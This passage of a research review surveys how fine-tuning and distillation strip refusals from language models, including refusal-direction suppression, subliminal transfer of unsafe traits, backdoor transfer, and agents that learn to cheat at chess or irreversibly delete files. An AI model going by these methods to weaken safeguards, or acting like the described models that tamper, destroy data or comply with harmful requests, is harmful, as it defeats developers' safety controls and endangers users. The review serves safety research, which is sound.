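The finding may explain why the effects of fine-tuning spread to topics outside the training data. If refusals about fraud and malware depend on the same signal, training that weakens it for one weakens it for the other. Tian and colleagues found evidence for this when they fine-tuned the Qwen coding model separately on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, two about cybersecurity and one about harm in general, and tested it on three sets of requests for malicious code. On all three sets, requests succeeded most often after training on the general dataset, at rates between 91.6% and 98.5%.

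A narrow signal should also be easy to disrupt. *HARC* (2026) tested a defence that strengthens the connection between a model's representations of harm and refusal. The defence failed after about 160 harmful examples, roughly as ordinary safety training did, while a method that alters activations more broadly partly resisted up to about 400. *HARC* attributes the difference to the small region of activation space that its defence modifies, which is all an attacker has to disturb.

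Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal can be controlled by families of directions that form cones in activation space. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and replies that the model lacks some ability, and found a distinct direction for each. However, adding activity along any of these directions had much the same effect, with fewer harmful answers but more needless refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, with further features that shape the style of each.

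The original results also varied between models. Arditi and colleagues tested models on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, with the direction suppressed and the default system prompts in place. Three Qwen models answered between 78.0% and 84.3% of the requests. The three Llama 2 models answered between 4.4% and 22.6%, so something besides that direction was still preventing them from answering.

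None of this shows what fine-tuning on harmful answers does to the signal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) sets out three possibilities. Harmful requests might produce less activity in the region that triggers refusal, the region itself might change, or the activations might move toward the region's edge, where a small disturbance can push them out of it.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning destroys the refusal signal. They trained chat models to accept harmful requests, then computed the average difference between the activations for those requests and for harmless ones. That difference still worked as a refusal direction. Adding it while the models processed harmless requests produced high refusal rates, close to those before fine-tuning, though the effect weakened slightly as the number of training examples grew. The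 refusal mechanism had apparently survived, but harmful requests no longer activated it strongly enough.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied whether a model that stops refusing has also stopped representing requests as harmful. They recorded activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply begins.

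They looked especially at the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply they clustered instead by whether the model was about to refuse. Representations of harm seem to form first, and the decision to refuse follows a few tokens later.

Clusters alone cannot show that the model uses this information, so the researchers changed the model's internal activity and observed its answers. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. A model that judges a request harmful usually refuses it, but here that judgement calls for an agreeable word, so the test separates judging harm from refusing. On harmless requests, adding activity along the harm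 direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding activity along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

To follow the representation of harm through fine-tuning, they used the score

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(a^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(a^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

where $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ at the end of the request, $L$ is the number of layers, and the two $\mu$ terms are the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests. The cosine measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. A positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful examples.

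The oracle was a copy of the target model with its refusals suppressed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the target on between 50 and 400 of the copy's answers. The fine-tuned models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the harm score for those requests hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used. Some prompting attacks changed the score more. Requests reworded to sound persuasive, for example, sometimes scored as harmless.

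Tian and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They fine-tuned two Llama models and the Qwen coding model on 300 harmful pairs, and the models then complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from benign ones using only the model's activations. In the later layers, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

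A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Tian and colleagues also trained new probes for each fine-tuned model, and they note that the original safety mechanism may have changed even though the information remains. Zhao and colleagues' score avoids retraining but detects a narrower range of harm. When they used it to classify requests from a moderation dataset unlike their own examples, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of the sexual content. Adding 50 examples of that category raised the figure to 94.1%. These results show that the models keep some representation of harm, although no single measurement captures every kind.

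Their results for different types of risk may also help explain why willingness spreads. Harm directions differed from one type to another, while refusal directions were more alike. A model may need separate representations to recognise fraud and hate speech but use much the same process to refuse both, and fine-tuning seems to affect mainly the shared process.

In models without this kind of fine-tuning, the representation of harm seems to grow clearer as a harmful answer proceeds. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through such answers and examined the activations there. The later the marker appeared, the easier it was to separate harmful from harmless text. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even as its activations indicate more and more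 clearly that the text is harmful.

### Whether model-written answers are easier to learn

Yang and colleagues expected a target to learn model-written answers with less damage because such text has low entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

If four words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Models tend to choose common phrasing and regular structure, while human writers vary more.

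The link with fine-tuning follows from the imitation loss. When a target with probabilities $q$ trains on text drawn from an oracle with probabilities $p$, its average loss per token is

$$-\sum_v p(v) \log q(v) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Training can reduce the second term on the right, the mismatch between the two models, but not the first, the oracle's entropy. Low-entropy text therefore has a lower minimum loss, and less of its training signal comes from arbitrary wording that the target could not have predicted. The mismatch can still be large, though. An oracle that always used the same odd phrases would have low entropy but be quite unlike the target, which would have to change more to imitate it.

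Yang and colleagues claimed that model-written text is easier to learn, citing Shu and colleagues (2023), who also trained on such text. The obedience examples that Qi and colleagues wrote by hand in 2023 do not test this claim, because they contained no harmful answers and had no model-written counterpart. Neither Yang's group nor Qi's compared human and model answers to the same harmful requests, so the claim remains a plausible hypothesis about this attack.

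### Similarity between safety data and later data

The explanations so far treat safety training as more or less fixed, but Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They hypothesized that safety training is less durable when its examples resemble the data a user later trains on, because the model has learned to be safe only within a narrow range of text.

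The researchers built their own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2 because Meta has not released its safety data. They trained each model on general instruction data and safety examples, which paired harmful requests with replies from Meta's chat model. To choose the safety examples, they ranked them by how similar their activations were to those of the later fine-tuning data, then trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar, and a random selection. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on the same later data and measured how many responses to harmful requests were unsafe.

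The abstract reports that low similarity reduced harmful output by up to 10.33 percentage points. That figure matches a test in which the later data were harmless summaries of conversations. Results were mixed for 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, the case closest to the oracle attack.

| Model and number of safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
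| Llama 2 7B, 5,000 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, 5,000 | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, 1,000 | 89.3% | 84.0% | 77.7% |

Similarity made no useful difference to the smaller model, but dissimilar safety data helped the larger one by 4 to 12 points. Part of that gap may have existed before any later fine-tuning, when the larger models trained on dissimilar data were already 5 to 6 points safer on average. Even in the best result in the table, two-thirds of responses were unsafe.

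The amount of safety data mattered somewhat more for the 7B model, though it did not prevent the collapse either. With all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples, unsafe responses rose from 3.3% to 64.0% after the harmful fine-tuning. With none, they rose from 63.3% to 75.3%. A set of 100 harmless examples that shared one format did slightly more damage than the harmful set, raising unsafe responses to 69.7% in the model trained on all the safety examples. Similarity may therefore help explain why some harmless datasets erode safety more than others, but it explains much less about why harmful answers erode it.

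### A physical model of inherited refusal

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, approach the question with mathematics from statistical physics. They reduce a model to two kinds of input, ordinary and hazardous, and two responses, answering and refusing. Let $R$ be the probability that it answers an ordinary input and $S$ the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. Their central relation is

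$$\operatorname{logit}(R) + \operatorname{logit}(S) = K, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(u) = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

where $K$ describes how well the model's responses distinguish the two kinds of input. A separate quantity sets its overall tendency to refuse. If $R$ and $S$ are both 95%, for example, $K$ is about 5.9. A model with the same $K$ and a weaker tendency to refuse might answer 99.7% of ordinary requests and refuse only 50% of hazardous ones.

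In distillation, the teacher affects the student somewhat as an external magnetic field affects a magnet. A teacher that refuses only hazardous inputs raises the student's $K$. The equations also imply that a teacher answering hazardous and harmless inputs equally readily, as an ideal oracle would, leaves $K$ unchanged but lowers the student's tendency to refuse. This resembles the finding that fine-tuned models still represent harm, although $K$ describes only a model's responses, not its activations.

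Du and colleagues compared one part of the theory with data from an earlier experiment that varied a single model's threshold for refusing. $K$ stayed roughly constant at 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16, which supports the trade-off within one model. They did not test the equations for teachers and students on data, and they present their results for distillation over several generations as predictions.

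### Which explanations compete

The explanations based on shallow safety training and the refusal direction are compatible because they describe the same behaviour at different levels. If harmful requests trigger a weaker refusal signal just before the reply begins, the most immediate effect will be on the reply's first word. Separate representations of harm and refusal are consistent with both explanations, and they account for how fine-tuning can weaken refusal but leave the model's recognition of harm in place.

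The studies disagree about how far into the reply the change extends. Qi and colleagues prevented most of the damage by protecting five tokens, while Tian and colleagues found a model that usually still opened with a refusal but then complied. The studies used different models and data, and fine-tuning may change the opening first and the rest of the reply with further training. Measuring both throughout a single training run would help settle this. Zhao and colleagues' results count against the claim that fine-tuning erases the refusal direction, but not against the claim that harmful requests stop activating it.

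Entropy and dataset similarity concern how efficiently training works, so either could matter regardless of which internal mechanism is right. But the entropy claim and the shallow-training account differ on why attacked models keep their other abilities. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the predictability of the oracle's text. If the shallow-training account is right, the target keeps its abilities because safety training had barely changed the later words of its answers, so it shouldn't matter who wrote the fine-tuning data. Training on human-written harmful answers would distinguish the two explanations, since only the entropy account predicts that these would damage the target's general abilities clearly more than the oracle's answers would.

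## Experiments that train on harmless answers from a compromised teacher

Fine-tuning on harmless data alone can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. The effect may be greater if the model that wrote the data no longer refuses harmful requests. A model trained on its algebra solutions or cooking advice could then become willing to answer such requests, and a reviewer who searched the dataset for harmful text would find none.

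### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. In the original experiment, as described in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), they instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on them. When the student and teacher shared a base model, the student came to prefer owls too.

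A teacher can pass on unsafe tendencies in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues altered a model's activations so that it cheated in a chess environment where tampering with the game is the only way to win. They then trained students, which started as copies of the unaltered model, on number sequences from the cheating teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers with random alterations of the same strength cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers from an altered model is not enough by itself to cause this effect. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

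Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical account, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version, with squared error in place of the imitation loss, shows why. Suppose a small change $d$ to the shared starting parameters produces the teacher. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some training input respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$, and one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

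$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad d^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The last quantity measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction. It is never negative for any input, so even training on a list of numbers can move the student toward a teacher that loves owls. If $d$ was a small training step that strengthened the preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step also strengthens it or leaves it unchanged.

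The argument gives no minimum size for the effect and covers only small steps. It also fails when the student and teacher start from different parameters, because the gap between their outputs then mostly reflects their different starting points, and the matrix $J$ is no longer the same for both.

### How much a shared base model matters

In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found that a skill also failed to pass to a model from a different family. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, collected its answers to unrelated instructions, and fine-tuned other models on those answers. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting in the best setup. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, no better than its 9.8% before training, although it reached 80.9% when trained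 directly on the task.

Later experiments found that a shared base model helps a lot but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia, a set of small research models whose developers varied the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated, then counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

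| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. Even the last row has too many successes to be explained by chance, but the typical effect there is less than a tenth of the effect within one model. Many of the strongest results across Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

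*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for larger chat models. A Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. The paper also cites work in which a trait passed between model families through natural-language text, which can contain more hints about a trait than numbers can.

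In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns to add a fixed pattern to its activations, much as researchers do when they strengthen or suppress the refusal direction. This could explain the family boundary, because the same pattern may not have the same meaning in another model. They compared two variants of OLMo 3 and found that a pattern extracted from either one helped predict text that the other wrote under the influence of the trait. Patterns from one family did not help predict text from another. Dubiński and colleagues think the explanation is incomplete, because a single pattern optimised for letter counting gained less than their best student did and failed on counts higher than those in its training data.

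### Suppressing refusal by degrees

If a student can learn a fixed pattern from unrelated text, it might learn to suppress refusal in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and weakened the refusal direction in each to five degrees. The weakened models answered 1,000 benign prompts. After discarding repetitive or failed responses, they fine-tuned an unmodified copy of the same model on each set of answers. They also trained a control student on the unweakened model's answers to the same prompts.

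They gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. To compare students whose teachers had lost different amounts of safety, they defined a transfer ratio:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $S$ is the attack success rate of a student and $T$ is that of its teacher. The numerator is the rise in the student's rate beyond what ordinary fine-tuning on benign answers causes, and the denominator is the rise in the teacher's rate. A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the teacher's loss of safety, and 1 means it inherited all of it. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, the ratio is $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. For Llama 2 at the second strongest, it is $(25-2)/(94-1) = 0.25$.

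| Suppression of refusal | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Level 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Level 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Level 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Level 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The table omits the mildest level because the Qwen teacher's rate rose by only one point there, so the ratio means little. At the strongest level, 19% of the Llama teacher's test responses were degenerate text, so König and colleagues consider the level 4 estimate the most reliable for Llama.

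The Qwen student's rate rose steadily with its teacher's. The Llama student's rate stayed at 5% or below while its teacher's climbed to 45%, then jumped to 25% when the teacher's reached 94%. König and colleagues interpret this as a threshold effect, in which Llama's own safety training counteracts the signal in the teacher's answers until the signal is strong enough to overcome it. They reject the simpler explanation that answers from mildly weakened teachers carry too little signal, because Qwen students changed at the same numerical settings.

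That argument is weaker than it looks, because each setting multiplies a direction whose length differs between the two models, so equal settings do not mean equal changes. No Llama teacher fell between 45% and 94%, so the student's rate could either jump or climb steeply over that range. Even for Qwen, the rise at level 2 is uncertain, because with 100 requests the 95% interval for 12% is about 7% to 20%, which overlaps with the control student's 3% to 12.5%. From level 3 upward, the Qwen results are clearly above the control.

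Harmless answers also had much less effect per example than harmful ones. The strongest effect on Llama 2, a rate of 33%, needed up to 1,000 harmless answers, while Yang and colleagues brought a Llama 2 model of the same size to 98.5% with 100 harmful ones. The two groups used different test requests and criteria, but the gap is probably too large for those differences to explain fully.

The control student rules out ordinary fine-tuning damage as the cause, but other simple explanations remain possible. A model with suppressed refusal may write slightly different answers even to benign prompts, with fewer caveats or a more eager tone, and a student could learn obedience from that visible style. Dubiński and colleagues tested the suppression of random directions in the chess experiment, but König and colleagues did not, so they could not confirm that the effect is specific to refusal. They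 also trained only one student at each level and relied on one automated judge. Above all, every student was a copy of its teacher's original model, so the experiment provides no evidence about students from other model families.

### Correct answers from a harm-accepting teacher

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, crossed that boundary with a different trait. They trained versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, on 22 short scenarios that end in a decision. One version of each model learned to accept harm and another learned to avoid it. Tang and Yen measured the result with ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager chooses between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Harm avoidance is the share of cases in which the model avoids the harmful action.

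The teachers then answered science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on one correct answer from each source. The students therefore saw the same questions, and none of the questions or answers involved a harmful request or a refusal. The table shows harm avoidance for the Qwen teachers and two of the three students.

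| Model | Harm-avoiding source | Original source | Harm-accepting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teachers | 56.3% | 50.6% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 58.7% | 45.6% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.1 8B students | 51.5% | 44.7% | 28.1% |

Qwen2.5 students trained by different teachers differed by 27.7 percentage points, and Granite students by 23.5 points. The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of the difference carried over to the students. The Granite result is the clearer evidence of transfer between families, because Granite comes from IBM, while Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are different base models from the same developer. One drawback was that students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to take practical actions that endangered only property.

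Mistral teachers had a weaker and less consistent effect. Their harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions differed by 26.8 points, yet the Granite students trained on their answers hardly differed. Students based on Ministral, which comes from the same developer as Mistral, shifted in the expected order but by smaller amounts. A shared developer therefore does not explain which pairs worked best, and Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

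The experiment could not show whether willingness to answer harmful requests passes between model families, because the two teachers were almost equally willing. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. Tang and Yen intended this, because they wanted to change the models' decisions without changing their refusals. Accordingly, the students' compliance did not vary consistently with the source of their training data. In a test of tool use, Qwen2.5 and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher more often chose a harmful tool when its name made the harm explicit, but other results in that test depended heavily on tool names and scoring.

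### What carries the difference

Both Qwen teachers gave correct answers, so the difference had to be in how they wrote them. Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, an idea from earlier work on number sequences. A token in one teacher's answer is divergent if the other teacher, given the same preceding text, would have predicted a different token. Only about 2% of the tokens were divergent, and many of those were ordinary words. "How" was divergent in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

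The researchers retrained the students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss. The gap in harm avoidance fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out an equal number of random tokens barely changed the gap for Qwen2.5 and slightly widened it for Granite. The divergence tokens therefore accounted for much more of the effect than their 2% share of the text, but the other 98% still accounted for a substantial part of it.

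Rewriting the teachers' answers did not remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had the three untrained student models paraphrase the answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student was still more harm-avoidant when the answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher. The difference ranged from 3.7 points when Ministral rewrote the answers for a Ministral student to 26.5 points when Granite rewrote them for Qwen2.5. The rewriters' own tendencies also sometimes raised or lowered harm avoidance, regardless of which teacher had supplied the answers.

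Tang and Yen next gave the students further safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in every student and raised compliance on HarmBench to 60% or more. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked better, raising harm avoidance from 31.0% to 39.3% for the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 28.1% to 65.5% for the Granite student. It also reduced their HarmBench compliance to 4.0% and 0.5%, respectively.

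Students of the unmodified teacher also improved and stayed ahead. Their lead shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Training on preference pairs modelled on ManagerBench also left a difference between the two groups of students. A model can therefore comply with few requests on a refusal benchmark and still have inherited a tendency that the benchmark does not measure.

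### Agents that inherit a preference for deletion

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as commands that read or delete files. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response. This teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained a copy of the original Llama model on the rest.

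They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this rise came from the terse training plans, which taught the student to commit to an action immediately. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks instead of deletion still chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. In a closer control, where the teacher was trained on the same 150 tasks but with reversible tools, the rate was 6.9%.

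Dang and colleagues then let the agents investigate before acting and ran the agents' commands in a simulated environment. The destructive-first rate was 24.9% for the student of the deletion-prone teacher, 4.9% for the closer control and 3.2% for the original model. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Students mostly respected explicit prohibitions on deletion, so the training changed their default behavior more than their behavior under clear instructions.

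Three runs of the main experiment that differed only in the random seed gave destructive-first rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Such variation could also affect König and colleagues' results, because each of their ratios depends on a single student. Their finding that Qwen students inherit some willingness to comply with harmful requests is fairly secure because it appears at several levels, but the difference between 0.44 and 0.61 may reflect chance.

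Filtering may itself have passed information to the student. It removed 39% to 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the controls' plans, so the mix of remaining tasks differed. But with larger models, the filter kept most plans and the students still changed, which suggests that this selection was not essential.

Dang and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on a Llama teacher's plans. Its average destructive-first rate was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three repetitions had a rate of only 3.6%. The controls used only Llama students, and random harmless training alone raised their rate by 15.2 points, so Qwen's 9.3-point rise is weak evidence that the preference passed from one model family to another. In a smaller test of preference for one file-permission command over its alternatives, the Qwen student's rate rose from 0%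 to 45%. Because this test had only 20 tasks, the researchers treat the result as a sign that an effect exists but don't rely on its size.

### Behaviour that appears only on cue

In the experiments described so far, the traits that passed to students either influenced the teacher broadly or came from a change that was active whenever the teacher wrote. A backdoor is narrower, because it changes behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a chosen trigger. The teachers refused these requests at least 98.5% of the time. Students then learned from the teachers' number sequences or their answers to ordinary questions.

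Students trained on this text inherited essentially none of the teachers' tendency to refuse triggered requests. Averaged over all triggers and both kinds of text, they refused 1.7% of these requests, compared with 2.2% for the original models. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities instead refused up to 85.5%. The same methods also passed on knowledge from teachers trained on benchmark questions, and in this case generated text was enough. A small Qwen student scored 56.3% on a science reasoning test after training on numbers generated by such a teacher, compared with 47.4% when the teacher had no benchmark training.

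Mansurov and colleagues think a backdoor leaves little trace in text that never includes the trigger, whereas training on a benchmark changes the teacher's output more widely. But they trained their student models on only 3,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a backdoor using 4.5 million plain number sequences. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. At its peak, the student did so for 17.0% of these prompts and never for prompts with a male name. It first showed the behaviour after about 3.4 million examples. Dang and colleagues' students did not inherit the preference of a teacher that favoured deletion only after a trigger phrase, although that teacher had learned it only weakly.

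These results matter for willingness to comply because a harmful request resembles a trigger, in that a compromised teacher might behave exactly like a safe one until it receives such a request. König and colleagues suppressed refusal while their teachers answered benign prompts, so the change could influence every answer the students learned from. If an uncensored model's training altered only its replies to harmful requests, its harmless answers might show less of the change. No study has yet compared these two kinds of teacher.

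More broadly, distillation can pass on a teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) reports experiments with thousands of image, audio and very small language models, comparing each student with controls that had not learned from the teacher. Where a student clearly came to resemble its teacher, agreement rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. In one image experiment, agreement on the teacher's errors rose by about 12 percentage points at the strongest teacher weighting, far more than agreement on its correct answers.

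Some of this asymmetry may arise because two competent classifiers already agree on most inputs that one of them gets right, which leaves more room for agreement to grow on errors. The study supports the general point that a student can pick up a teacher's faults without gaining much of its skill. But because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities and the tasks didn't involve refusal, it provides little evidence about how readily willingness to comply with harmful requests passes through harmless text.

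### Within a family and across families

Experiments on willingness to answer harmful requests have covered only students that began as copies of the teacher's original model. König and colleagues found that training on the teacher's harmless answers raised compliance in both models they tested, by amounts that depended on the model and on how far the teacher had degraded. Transfer of this trait between related models, such as two sizes or generations of Llama, has not been tested. Dang and colleagues found that deletion preferences passed between Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, but less strongly than between two copies of the larger model.

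The best evidence of transfer between model families is Tang and Yen's Granite result, in which Granite students took on a Qwen teacher's readiness to risk harm for a goal but did not become more compliant on HarmBench. Text that includes reasoning may transmit such a tendency more easily than numbers do, because the teacher makes many small choices of wording that a model from another family can also represent. That would fit the weak transfer of animal preferences through numbers. But the letter-counting skill did not transfer between families even through ordinary prose, so the kind of trait probably matters too.

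Access to a teacher's probabilities makes more kinds of transfer possible. Tang and colleagues used a biased teacher's probabilities to score the students' own writing, and an animal preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with compatible vocabularies. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports substantial transfer of misaligned behaviour under a similar kind of training, even when a model from another family had written the text. Transfer was strongest when the text came from the teacher's own family. These methods require control over the student's training, so a customer who can only upload example conversations to a fine-tuning service cannot use them.

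Training on harmful answers can work across model families. Zhan and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's refusals by training it on answers from a Llama oracle. Those answers show compliance directly, so the target can learn it without sharing the oracle's internal representations. To find out whether harmless answers can also transfer compliance across families, researchers would have to repeat König and colleagues' experiment with students from another family, several runs for each teacher, and controls that suppress random directions.

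## How the attack differs from model extraction, and what reported campaigns show

Model extraction and the oracle attack can both involve training one model on another's answers, but extraction aims to copy a model's capabilities or parameters, not its willingness to comply with harmful requests. During 2026, AI companies reported large extraction campaigns against their models and warned that the resulting copies lack safeguards. These campaigns collected answers, mostly about coding and reasoning, from safety-trained models, so they are not examples of the oracle attack.

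### From solving for parameters to imitating answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated extraction against commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They copied models that were small by today's standards, such as decision trees and logistic regressions, and the services returned a confidence score with each prediction. A logistic regression computes a probability $f(x)$ from a list of input values $x$:

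$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} = w \cdot x + b$$

The model's parameters are the weights $w$, one for each input value, and the constant $b$. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns. A model with 20 input values has 21 parameters, so 21 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. The copy then matches the original apart from rounding.

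Nobody can copy a whole chat model this way, because it has billions of parameters and the service usually returns only text. Extraction of language models therefore usually means imitation, in which a developer trains another model on the source model's answers, using the same loss as the oracle attack. The student learns to behave like the source on the kinds of request in the data, although its parameters may be quite different. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

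AI companies call unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Distillation is also an ordinary technique, and the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of developers making smaller and more efficient versions of their own flagship models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic considered the adversarial campaigns a breach of their terms of service, and therefore of contract.

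Even that distinction is unclear in practice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, describes distillation as an industry standard and says that distilling from closed models has long been a grey area. The Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned mostly from Chinese open-weight ones. The US company xAI has also distilled from OpenAI's models.

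| | Oracle attack | Model extraction by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker copies | Willingness to comply with harmful requests | Skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use |
| From whom | An uncensored model, which can be weak | Usually a stronger proprietary model |
| Whether the source's owner objects | Often not, since the attacker may have downloaded the oracle or made it | Yes, because the use breaches the terms of service |
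| Which model becomes worse | The target, which loses its refusals | Neither, in skill; the student may be less safe than the source |
| Who can intervene | The company that runs the fine-tuning, if there is one, and any company that hosts the oracle | The source's provider, during data collection |

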